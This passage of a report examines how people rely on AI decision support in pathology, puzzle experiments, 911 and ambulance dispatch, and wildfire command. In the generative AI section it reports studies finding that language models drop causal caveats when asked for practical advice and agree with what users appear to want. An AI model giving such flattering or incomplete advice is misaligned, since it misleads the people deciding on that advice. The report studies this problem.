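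Suppose the true figure is 38%, the pathologist first says 40% and the AI says 20%. A final answer of 30% shows anchoring, because the AI has pulled the estimate towards its own, but the decision to run the test is still right. A final answer of 22% shows anchoring and automation bias, because a right decision has become a wrong one. The usual measure of the pull is the weight of advice,

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I},$$

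where $I$ is the first estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate. It is 0.5 for the answer of 30% and 0.9 for the answer of 22%.

In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the pathologist's own first estimate 0.55. People usually give advice a weight of about 0.3, but giving it more isn't irrational in itself, since anyone with an equally good and independent adviser should average the two estimates. Worryingly, the AI's estimate still influenced the final answer, though less strongly, when it was less accurate than the pathologist's own.

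The experiment probably overstates how much the AI influenced the pathologists. None of them repeated the task without the AI, and people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number. A pathologist's new estimate and the AI's estimate would both tend to follow the true value, so the AI would appear to have some influence even if every pathologist ignored it.

Pathologists moved to the AI's side of the 25% line in 67 of 560 assisted estimates, correcting an error 29 times and creating one 38 times. Rosbach and colleagues count the 38 new errors as automation bias, a rate of 7%, close to the 6–11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. As in the West Point study, the 560 estimates include cases where over-reliance was impossible, so the rate among cases where it was possible must be higher.

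The AI reduced the average error of the estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12, but the changes that moved estimates across the decision threshold did more harm than good. A hospital that measured only the average error would conclude that the AI had helped. Similarly, a flood forecast could become more accurate on average but mislead the commander when the water is near the evacuation level.

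More experienced participants relied on the AI less, as did those who were more confident when working alone. Relying on it less is not always an advantage, since they may also have ignored good advice. But the more confident people were in their assisted answers, the more closely those answers followed the AI.

### What generative AI adds

The students in the simulator could check the aid against gauges on the same screen, but someone who reads a chatbot's briefing on a rival company often has only the briefing. The evidence may be in a filing or news story that the briefing does not cite, and finding it could take longer than writing the briefing from scratch. On the heuristic account, people are least likely to check in this situation.

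Fluent writing makes a language model's advice easier to accept. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) argues that readers can mistake an answer that is easy to read for one that is well reasoned, although it doesn't test this with an experiment of its own. A gauge reading is either in the red zone or not, but a language model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong figure. It also sounds as confident about tax law as about flood defences, so its tone gives readers few clues about which subjects it is weak on.

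Models can also leave out uncertainty they are able to express. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four leading models on six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data could not show that one caused the other. This caveat appeared in 92–100% of responses when the prompt asked for an academic examination of the evidence, but in only 7–18% when it asked for practical advice on the same data. When the prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only one response in 200 included the caveat.

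A short follow-up asking the model to reconsider the causal relationships restored the warning in 71–100% of cases. So the models could recognise the problem, but an executive who asked what to do would probably never have heard about it. Okumura tested models, not their users, so the experiment doesn't show how many executives would have decided differently.

Okumura links the missing warnings to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with what the user seems to want. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that match their expectations. Agreement is a particular problem for decision support because disagreement prompts many people to check. If a director asks a chatbot to assess an acquisition and makes clear that she favours it, a favourable answer looks like an independent opinion but may just reflect her own.

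### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 volunteers from a university laboratory and Prolific, a recruitment website for online studies. The participants were not making decisions in their own line of work.

Participants answered seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Some participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had given it hidden instructions to provide the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

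The first experiment, run in a laboratory, had 359 participants. Those with access to the chatbot opened it for just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The second figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided, and participants without the chatbot were right only 45.8% of the time. The change in accuracy is a better measure. Participants with access to the chatbot were right 71.0% of the time when it gave right answers and 31.5% when it gave wrong ones. When the chatbot was wrong, they therefore gave about 31% fewer right answers than participants without it. This drop is serious but much smaller than "79.8%" suggests, and it includes puzzles for which participants never opened the chatbot.

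Average confidence was 77.0% among people who had the chatbot and 65.3% among those who did not, and it was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers. This comparison doesn't isolate people who followed wrong advice, but in the third experiment participants rated their confidence in each answer separately. They were more confident when the chatbot was available (82.2%) than when it was not (77.5%), and about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. More confident answers were still more likely to be right.

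The third experiment, with 450 Prolific volunteers, tested whether motivation helps. Half received a small payment for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice after opening the chatbot | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Right without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
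| Right when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People given payment and feedback rejected wrong advice more than twice as often as people without them. Yet wrong advice from the chatbot lowered their accuracy to 19 percentage points below their unaided level, compared with 12 points for the other group. Motivated people reason better alone, so bad advice can reduce their accuracy by more. The unaided figures are rough because each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot.

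These results don't distinguish between the heuristic and overtrust accounts, because the experiment combined payment, which should make people put in more effort, with feedback, which should correct an inflated opinion of the chatbot. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, as the overtrust account predicts. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected people's trust.

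The word "surrender" also goes beyond what the experiments measured. Shaw and Nave counted every case in which someone followed a wrong answer as surrender, but a participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same in the data as one who accepted the answer without scrutiny.

### Time pressure

Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. The usual theory is that it does, because they have less attention to spare. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people relied on automation more when time was short and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less.

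In the study, pathologists had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. With the countdown, their average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). They changed a right decision to a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, their final estimates were on average 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 points without it. But the estimates varied so widely that, with so few cases, the difference could easily be chance.

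In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 laboratory and online participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline did not make them more likely to follow wrong advice, which they did 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for participants without a deadline. Those with the deadline also opened the chatbot slightly less often.

The two experiments differed in how long it took to get the advice. The pathologists had the AI's estimate in front of them, so using it was quicker than examining the image. The puzzle-solvers had to open a chat, ask and read the reply before the clock ran out. Time pressure may therefore increase reliance on an alert that appears by itself and reduce reliance on a tool that someone has to consult. If so, time pressure is more likely to cause over-reliance on a dispatcher's automatic warning than on a chatbot in the command centre.

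A good system is also most useful when time is short. Without the chatbot, the deadline cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same deadline, people who used the chatbot regularly were right 71.3% of the time when its answers were correct, but 12.1% when its answers were wrong. People who rejected a wrong answer often still failed, because they had to solve the puzzle themselves in the seconds that remained. Under the deadline, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of the cases in which they had consulted it.

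## Emergency calls and ambulance dispatch

*Survey* (Carey, 2026) reports that 42% of 911 centres in the United States are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals who responded thought centres should first use AI for routine tasks such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency calls. In some control rooms, software already advises dispatchers on which callers are in danger and which can wait.

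### One call from answer to dispatch

Dispatch software may begin by transcribing the emergency call. *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* describes commercial systems that pick out important details, suggest questions the dispatcher might otherwise miss and draft the case notes. The dispatcher can skip a suggested question or correct the text, which she can check against what she heard. She is least able to notice a mistake when the software translates from a language she doesn't know, because she then loses that check.

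A second program can search the conversation for signs of a particular condition. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a system in Copenhagen in which one neural network transcribed the call and a classifier used the text to estimate the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest, updating the estimate every second. If the probability passed a set threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The alert came with no explanation, and the dispatcher could act on it or ignore it.

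The dispatcher asks scripted questions and uses the answers to classify the emergency. Software can suggest a faster or slower response for a caller, and the dispatcher can reject the suggestion. The software can also rank everyone who is waiting. A ranking is harder to reject, because the dispatcher would have to reassess the whole queue to know whether the order is wrong.

The last step is to choose an ambulance. Dispatchers in Canberra see every crew on a live map, along with how long each has been on a job or at a hospital. In the ACT Emergency Services Agency's *Behind the scenes*, one dispatcher says the system "doesn't make the decision for you". Other software recommends a vehicle. The nearest one isn't always the best choice, because crews differ in what they can do and sending one may leave an area without cover. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty*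 (2026) proposes a method that accounts for how each choice affects the service's ability to respond to later emergencies.

Suppose a dispatch system recommends an ambulance six minutes away over one four minutes away because the nearer one is the only cover for the northern suburbs. Unless the screen shows this reason, the dispatcher can't tell whether the advice is good or the location data is wrong, and she will probably send the nearer ambulance.

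### The Copenhagen trial

Cardiac arrest is an obvious use for AI alerts because each minute without CPR lowers the chance of survival, and a dispatcher who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to start chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether such alerts help dispatchers recognise more arrests. The calls date from September 2018 to December 2019, so the software is much older than today's language models. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks' training in handling emergency calls.

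The model processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 about confirmed cardiac arrests that no ambulance crew had witnessed. It identified more of these arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests detected (sensitivity) | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly left alone (specificity) | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real (positive predictive value) | 17.8% | 55.8% |

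More than four in five of the model's alerts were wrong because cardiac arrests are so rare. The model flagged only 2.6% of calls that did not involve a cardiac arrest, but there were about 168,000 of these calls, so it produced more than 4,300 false alerts, compared with fewer than 950 correct ones.

When the model suspected a cardiac arrest during the trial, a computer decided at random whether the dispatcher would see an alert. Of the 5,242 calls in which this happened, the alert appeared in 2,581. In the other 2,661, the system hid the alert but recorded its time. The researchers had told dispatchers to immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician on board if they heeded an alert.

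The main comparison covers only 654 of these calls. Blomberg and colleagues left out the false alerts because they were studying whether dispatchers recognised real arrests. They also left out repeat calls about the same patient, calls made after someone had begun CPR, and arrests that ambulance crews witnessed.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
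| Average time until the model's alert | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised the arrest | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time until CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

Seeing the model's alert made little difference to how quickly dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest. They recognised it 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

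Even when the alerts were visible and dispatchers recognised the arrest, at least 90 of the 296 callers received no CPR instructions. Some callers couldn't reach the patient. A better detector would not have removed this obstacle or any others, because the dispatchers had already recognised the arrest.

### Why the alerts made so little difference

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests despite a correct alert on the screen, which looks like under-reliance. But the trial also had little chance of finding a benefit.

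The researchers planned for enough calls to detect a gain of ten percentage points, the gap between the model and the dispatchers in their previous study. But dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5 points. The counts imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of about 6.8. The researchers would have needed roughly 1,700 arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points.

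Dispatchers no doubt did so well in the trial partly because it included only arrests that the model had also detected, which were probably those with the clearest signs. The model's advantage across all calls therefore overstated how much its alerts could help. Control rooms that recognise fewer arrests might have more to gain. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* cites studies in which dispatchers recognised from 46% to 98% of arrests.

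The group without alerts allows a rough estimate of under-reliance. If dispatchers had missed arrests at the same rate as in that group, they would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests with visible alerts. They missed 22. Taken at face value, the alerts corrected about eight mistakes and dispatchers failed to act on correct advice in the other 22 cases, an under-reliance rate of about 73%. With numbers this small, chance could explain all eight corrections.

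The dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts. Obeying every alert in both groups would have led them to recognise 54 more arrests, but it would also have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 1,519, or 2.7%. That is about 28 extra dispatches for each additional arrest recognised, although the true number may be somewhat lower because the 54 exclude some real arrests. By the override rule, obeying an alert that the dispatcher doubts is worthwhile only if missing an arrest is more than about 28 times as harmful as one unnecessary emergency dispatch. Many people would accept that trade-off because the patient may die, but when an ambulance service has no vehicles to spare, the extra dispatches keep other patients waiting.

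Dispatchers in Copenhagen probably disregarded alerts because most of the ones they saw were false. The number of alerts is an unlikely cause, since the whole control room received only about five a day over 16 months and most dispatchers would have seen few in a shift. Reducing the number would help with *alert fatigue*, in which people respond less and less to alerts because they see so many that need no action, but only more accurate alerts would give dispatchers better grounds to believe them. Blomberg and colleagues also recommend improving the model's specificity. Establishing whether dispatchers had tired of the alerts would require checking whether they heeded fewer of them as the months went by.

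The lack of an explanation may have mattered too. A dispatcher who saw that the alert was based on the words "snoring" and "won't wake up" could have asked about the patient's breathing straight away. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have trained dispatchers more. They also point out that the same dispatchers handled calls with and without visible alerts, so what they learned from the alerts may have improved their performance on calls without them, making the alerts look less useful than they were.

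The trial could not test for omission errors, because it included only calls that the model flagged as possible cardiac arrests. The model missed about 15% of all arrests, and a dispatcher who trusts it may take the lack of an alert as a sign that there is no arrest. During the trial, dispatchers had little reason to do so, since the system hid half the alerts and server problems kept it from processing a quarter of all calls. In everyday use, they would see every alert and have more reason to rely on the lack of one, so the risk of omission errors would be greater.

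### Ranking patients and assigning ambulances

Researchers have done little since then to settle whether such alerts work. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from July 2026, includes only three studies on recognising cardiac arrest and activating the emergency response. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a scoping review from September 2026, classifies five studies as dispatch support, only one of them a randomised trial.

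Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, ran a randomised test of a different decision, which patient should get the first free ambulance. At two sites in Sweden, they studied periods when more patients needed an ambulance than there were ambulances available. Nurses had already judged that these patients needed a low-priority ambulance. For a random half, the nurses could use risk scores from a machine-learning model to help them choose. An alert during a call draws the dispatcher's attention away from the caller, whereas these scores help with a comparison that the nurse has to make anyway.

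Dispatchers may be least willing to use software in complex emergencies, even though helping people manage complexity is a major reason for introducing it. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) analysed how dispatchers used a system that automatically assigns ambulances to medical emergencies. As events became more complex, dispatchers used the system less and chose ambulances manually instead.

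The dispatchers may have been right to use the system less in complex events. In a motorway crash, for example, a caller may mention that the southbound lanes are blocked, and the software may not account for this when it picks the nearest ambulance. A complex event also gives the software more chances to make a mistake. But dispatchers may have been giving up useful help just when they had too much to keep track of. Whether they were better off without the system can't be judged from how often they used it. Researchers would need to compare manual and automatic assignments in equally complex events to see which got suitable crews to patients sooner.

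*Between Compliance and Complexity* emphasises transparency and trust, and the example of the ambulance six minutes away suggests why transparency could matter more in complex events. A dispatcher can quickly check a recommendation to send one ambulance to one patient, but with four casualties and three crews, she may need longer to work out the reasons for the recommendation than to assign the crews herself.

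### Where critical care dispatchers could use help

In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) studied the work of dispatchers in Wales to find out whether AI could help and, if so, where. Most developers instead build a model first and then look for a place to use it. The paper cites the Copenhagen trial as an example of an impressive algorithm that failed to improve human decisions.

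The Welsh ambulance service receives nearly 2,000 emergency medical calls a day. In its control centre, a critical care clinician and an experienced allocator work 12-hour shifts, watching a constantly changing list of all these calls. They look for patients who would benefit from a team that can bring intensive care to the scene by helicopter or car. On average, they send a team to 15 incidents a day, or fewer than one call in 130.

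Wilson and colleagues watched the pair over several shifts, attended training days and discussed the decisions with staff away from the desk. The researchers identified three main decision steps and concluded that the first was the most promising one to support unobtrusively. Most of the communication they recorded was between the pair, who often updated each other without being asked. A tool that demanded attention could therefore interrupt the communication the pair use to keep track of events.

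The same error rate can be far more tolerable in a tool that helps people search a list than in one that interrupts them. Suppose the Welsh team had a model as accurate as the one in Copenhagen, with 85.0% sensitivity and 97.4% specificity. Each day it would flag about 13 of the 15 suitable incidents and about 52 others, so four flags in five would be wrong. Pop-up alerts for all of these would be a nuisance, but highlighting them in the list of 2,000 calls would direct the clinician to 65 that included most of the suitable ones.

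The clinician might stop reading the other 1,935 calls, even though two of them would also need a team. If she passes over a call at the first step, it may never reach the later steps, where a colleague could catch the mistake. Wilson and colleagues studied the work before anyone had built a tool for it, so it is still untested whether dispatchers would accept the help and whether it would make them less vigilant.

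### Seattle's use of AI on 911 calls

The Copenhagen alerts prompted dispatchers to send more help, whereas Seattle's AI prompts them to transfer some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance. In June, Beekman (2026) revealed in the *Seattle Times* article *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that software from Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen model, was listening to all of the city's 911 medical calls. Since December 2023, the software has shown dispatchers a message suggesting a transfer when it detects a caller who seems suitable for the nurse line.

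The Fire Department had worked with Corti since before the pandemic. At first it used the AI to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions on completed calls. When it began using live prompts, it did not tell callers, and it confirmed their use only in May 2026, two months after the newspaper began asking. The city listed a test of Corti among its many AI pilots, according to *The Urbanist*, a local news site, but few callers would have known to look there.

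The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, runs the nurse line from Texas. Nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. In 2022 the department exempted ambulances ordered by these nurses from its arrival-time standards and stopped tracking how long patients waited for them.

That year Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher transferred her. She was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and the contractor, and the contractor settled in the summer of 2026. The live prompts did not yet exist, so they can't have contributed to her death. But the same relaxed rules apply to patients dispatchers now transfer after a prompt.

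The department defends the system by saying that dispatchers make the final decision. Its officials told Beekman that nobody penalises a dispatcher for ignoring a prompt. At a council hearing in September, fire chief Harold Scoggins said that the dispatcher "can send that call to the nurse line or not", as Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. Scoggins also argued that the nurse line relieves a service that has too few ambulances for a growing number of calls. A correct prompt can help save a life if it keeps an ambulance free for someone in cardiac arrest.

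Critics object mainly to the secrecy and the lack of checks. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that anyone wrongly sent out of the 911 system has a right to know how it happened, and that people in an emergency can't choose another number to call. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the same university, did not understand how the department had avoided a review under the city's surveillance ordinance.

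A technology officer in the city government raised similar concerns in 2019. According to *The Daily Chronicle*'s *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), she warned the department that AI could worsen bias in life-or-death decisions and recommended that it plan to share details with the public. Her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, as FireRescue1 reports in *Tech officer* (2026), and experts now want the department to suspend the prompts until it has completed a public evaluation. If speech recognition garbles an accented caller's description of chest pain, a program that screens for minor complaints may miss the symptom. Nobody has published results showing whether this happens in Seattle.

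The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers another Corti product, an app that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients at the scene. Crews are to tell patients about the transcription and leave it off if a patient objects. The assessment doesn't cover the live prompts, which affect whether an ambulance comes.

The department's data on the prompts mostly cover how often dispatchers transfer calls. In 2024 Corti announced that transfers to the nurse line had risen by 50%, but the department later corrected the figure to 32%. The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, who co-authored the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent in how often they used the nurse line, but they didn't. Sayre nevertheless told a 2025 symposium that the system had been shown to work and that the next step was to use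 it for more serious calls.

The 32% rise in transfers suggests that the prompts influenced decisions, though other changes over the same period may have contributed. The rise includes both right and wrong transfers, so it can't be used to tell whether decisions improved.

Dispatchers should be more cautious here than in Copenhagen and refuse a transfer unless they are very sure of it. Obeying a wrong prompt to transfer may leave a seriously ill person waiting for hours, whereas obeying a false cardiac arrest alert wastes an ambulance journey. But dispatchers in a busy control room are under pressure to transfer, because each transfer frees an ambulance.

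Dispatchers are also unlikely to learn from wrong transfers. If a dispatcher ignores a prompt and sends an ambulance to someone with a minor complaint, the crew will find out, but a seriously ill caller's call "disappears from the 911 system" once she transfers it (Westside Seattle, *Gun violence "crisis" prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant*, 2026). She will therefore hear about unnecessary ambulances more often than about dangerous transfers, and may come to trust the prompts more than she should.

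In May 2026 the department had no figures to publish on whether the prompts helped or harmed callers. In September officials said that the University of Washington was evaluating the program, but gave no details. The Copenhagen method of hiding a random half of the prompts and comparing what happens to the patients would suit this question well. The evaluators would need to know how long transferred patients waited and whether they turned out to be seriously ill. Beekman reports that the city leaves the contractor to track those waits and would need the contractor's agreement to change this.

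## Advice to incident commanders and control rooms

Once crews are on their way to a wildfire, the incident commander has to work out where the fire is, where it is going and what to do about it. California's state fire service, CAL FIRE, uses software for each. Each tool depends partly on the one before, so a wrong location in the first minute can soon lead to a wrong forecast.

### Detecting the fire

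CAL FIRE receives smoke alerts from ALERTCalifornia, a network of cameras that the University of California San Diego runs on peaks and towers. Each camera turns full circle every two minutes while AI software searches the images for smoke. The software alerts a dispatch centre, where a person verifies the fire.

According to CAL FIRE's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion*, more than 1,300 cameras have alerted the agency to 3,600 fires, over half of them before anyone called 911. That share excludes fires the cameras missed. CAL FIRE's area had 7,553 wildfires in 2024, according to Government Technology's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911*. The cameras detected 1,668 of them (22%). They detected 636 before the first 911 call, or about one in twelve of all wildfires in the area.

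A dispatcher should therefore treat the absence of fire on the cameras as very weak evidence that there is no fire. Craig Clements, who directs a fire weather laboratory at San José State University, points out that the cameras can't see through mountains or to the bottom of a canyon. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) reports that of 817 fires in 2024, 49.8% started within 10 km of a camera and 92.8% within 32 km. These figures are upper limits on the network's coverage at those distances, because the model assumes that a camera never misses a fire inside its radius.

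Figures on false alarms are scarce. The Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires* (2023) reports that in the first two months of the 2023 pilot, the software flagged 128 incidents before any 911 call, and 77 of them (about 60%) were confirmed fires. *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026), published by Microsoft, which helps develop the software, mentions the 77 but not the other 51. The software has changed since the pilot and now processes more than 7 million images a day, so even one mistake per million images would mean about seven false alerts a day across the state.

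The Copenhagen dispatchers got cardiac arrest alerts with no explanation, but people who check smoke alerts can look at the camera feed. They may still make the same mistake as the software, because a distant dust cloud can look like smoke. If they confirm a false alert, engines leave for a fire that doesn't exist and are unavailable for the next real one. A fire that the software misses will be larger by the time the commander has to deal with it.

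It is harder to show that early alerts keep fires small. In 2023, crews contained the Trotter Fire at 52 acres, and ALERTCalifornia's founder, Neal Driscoll, estimates that it might have reached nearly 4,000 without the AI. Nobody can check that estimate, because nobody can observe how the same fire would have spread without the AI.

### The shared picture of events

A commander on the ground sees only part of a large fire and relies on maps for the rest. CAL FIRE makes some of these maps with airborne cameras. *Fire Intelligence Briefing*, a slide presentation by the agency's intelligence chief, SeLegue, shows how specialists combine aerial images with camera alerts, vehicle positions and heat detections for commanders and dispatch centres.

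CAL FIRE reports that one of its mapping aircraft produced over 250 map products in 2026, but not how accurate they were or how old they were when they reached a commander. FireGuard, another of its sources, offers a way to estimate the likely delay. This national programme tracks fires from satellites and drones and often updates their positions every 15 minutes. Cardil used FireGuard data in *Performance of operational fire spread models in California* to measure how fast fires spread. The average was 0.55 km/h, and the fastest 1% spread at 2.91 km/h or more. In 15 minutes, a fire moving at the average speed would advance about 140 metres, and one of the fastest 1% would advance more than 700. A commander who assumes the map shows the fire's current edge could send a crew down a road that is already burning.

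CAL FIRE also uses AI to map buildings, evacuation routes and defensible space (the cleared ground around a house) across 31 million acres, according to FireRescue1's *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning* (2026). If the software misses a row of cabins, any count of threatened buildings that relies on the map will be too low, and the commander is unlikely to notice.

### Forecasting the spread

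CAL FIRE forecasts how fires will spread using Wildfire Analyst, a program from the company Technosylva that automatically simulates each reported fire. The program relies only partly on AI. Its core is a set of equations, some from 1972, for how fire moves through vegetation, given the wind and slope. Machine learning supplies some of the inputs, including vegetation maps and estimates of vegetation moisture.

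Cardil, who works for Technosylva, compared the program's predictions with the actual spread of 1,853 fires from 2019 to 2021. The predicted speed was off by 47% on average. The error was 26% in shrubs, 38% in grass and about 67% in timber. Cardil considers this accurate enough to use in real time during the first hours of a fire. The simulations ran automatically, and an analyst who adjusts the inputs during a fire may get more accurate predictions.

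The direction of the error matters more to a commander than its average size. In timber, where fires spread fastest on average, the program mostly underestimated their speed. Suppose it forecasts that a forest fire will move at 0.5 km/h towards a village 3 km away, which would give the commander six hours. If that forecast is 67% below the true speed, the fire is moving at 1.5 km/h and will arrive in two hours.

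The program also tended to predict too slow a spread when the wind was light, especially in timber, so its forecasts need the largest safety margin in those conditions. Under the override rule, a commander should already be very sure before following advice not to evacuate, and the program's known tendency to underestimate the fire is a reason to be less sure of that advice.

### From forecast to recommendation

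The same software uses each simulation to score, from 1 to 5, how hard the fire will be to contain in the first hour or two. This score, called the Initial Attack Assessment, combines the fire's simulated speed and flame length with the difficulty of the terrain. A high score is a reason for a dispatcher to send more engines, but it doesn't correspond to a set number of them.

In *Assessing the suppression difficulty of wildland fires for initial attack response*, Cardil, Jiménez-Ruano and colleagues compared the scores with the outcomes of 26,907 California fires from 2020 to 2023, counting a fire as contained if it stayed below 4 hectares (about 10 acres). Several of the researchers work for Technosylva. The last column of the table is derived from the paper's figures.

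| Score | Fires | Contained | Escaped (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,220 | 98.3% | 330 |
| 2 | 2,175 | 95.5% | 100 |
| 3 | 4,246 | 94.5% | 230 |
| 4 | 809 | 92.8% | 60 |
| 5 | 457 | 84.2% | 70 |

The score ranks fires correctly by risk, but it poorly predicts which individual fires will escape. Crews contained five out of six of the highest-scoring fires. About 40% of the fires that escaped had the lowest score, 1, because most fires do. A dispatcher who sent a minimal response to every fire that scored 1 would seldom regret it, yet those fires burned about 355,000 hectares in four years.

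The containment rates also depend on how people responded. CAL FIRE was already using the score in these years, so a score of 5 may have prompted larger responses that contained some of the fires, making correct warnings look like false alarms afterwards. Cardil and colleagues couldn't allow for this because they had no data on how many engines or aircraft attended each fire.

During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, the software simulated 360 fires across California in four days. Nine scored 5, including the Palisades and Eaton fires, which killed at least 31 people. Crews kept the other seven small, but a commander could not have used the score to tell those seven from the two disasters. Two fires that scored only 3 grew to more than 300 hectares each, possibly because crews were busy elsewhere.

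The score can be wrong because the simulation started from the wrong location. The first coordinates that fire departments record are sometimes wrong, and may put the fire beside a road when it is up a slope. The software then simulates a fire in the wrong vegetation and terrain. The commander sees a score of 2 and has no reason to suspect the location unless someone compares it with the camera image.

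A score can also go out of date. Oregon's Lionshead Fire scored 2 when lightning started it in August 2020, and at first it did spread slowly. Three weeks later, a historic windstorm drove it into populated areas, where it destroyed 264 homes. The score wasn't wrong, because it covers only the first two hours, but a commander who still had it in mind in September would have been misled.

CAL FIRE's analysts can run the simulation in a mode that estimates how much time a community would have to evacuate if a fire were burning nearby. *Fire Intelligence Briefing* suggests using these estimates to set trigger points. For example, a commander might agree in advance to order an evacuation once the fire crosses a certain ridge. The slides include no figures on how well such trigger points have worked. If the forecast underestimates the spread through timber, the chosen ridge will be too close to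 the town, and a commander who follows the plan exactly can still order the evacuation too late.

### Language models on wildfire tasks

General-purpose language models are at an earlier stage. Fire agencies use chatbots to answer the public and are testing generative tools for operations. In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave wildfire tasks to 35 models that had no special training for them, and examined six closely, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. This was a benchmark, so no commander acted on the results.

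In one task, six models had to predict how many people officials would report working on a fire the next day. None of them beat the assumption that the number would stay the same. That assumption was off by about 15% of the fire's average staffing, and the models were off by 16–19%. Giving the models examples of similar past fires made five of the six less accurate. Two mostly applied the middle value of the examples, which would look like reasoned advice to anyone who saw only the answer.

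This task is a harsh test because staffing often changes little from one day to the next. It also measures how well a model predicts what officials will do, which may differ from what the fire requires. A model that correctly estimated that a fire needed 200 more firefighters would score worse if officials didn't send them.

The six models also missed 36–49% of the images that contained smoke. When they could compare each image with an earlier clear one from the same camera, they found more of the smoke, but four of them also raised more false alarms. They were far better at looking up facts in a database of past fires, answering at least 88% of the questions correctly with access to it and at most 16% without. A commander can therefore trust a model more when it retrieves a record than when it answers from memory.

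While building the benchmark, Zhao and colleagues found 67 aerial images of a fire with the same recorded maximum temperature, exactly 187.424 °C, evidently because something had cut off the higher readings. The published labels used 200 °C as the threshold for flames, so they described these fires as smouldering or absent. In a live system, the same fault could mislead a commander as easily as a model, because the map would show a burning hillside as safe.

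### Tests with commanders and emergency managers

Researchers know little about how often commanders would catch such errors. Shams's *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management* reviewed 27 articles and reports, most of them conceptual or based on simulations, and found that they overlooked how emergency managers decide when to rely on AI and when to override it. Liu, Chu and Feng's *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (2026) reviewed 198 studies and found that researchers had done little to validate the algorithms that support decisions, let alone people's use of them.

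Simulated responders can't fill this gap. In *What to Automate, When, and Why*, Dert, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) built a computer model of a crisis team and varied how much the team automated and how its members trusted one another and the system. Such a model can show what would follow if people trusted AI in a certain way, but researchers still have to find out how people actually trust it.

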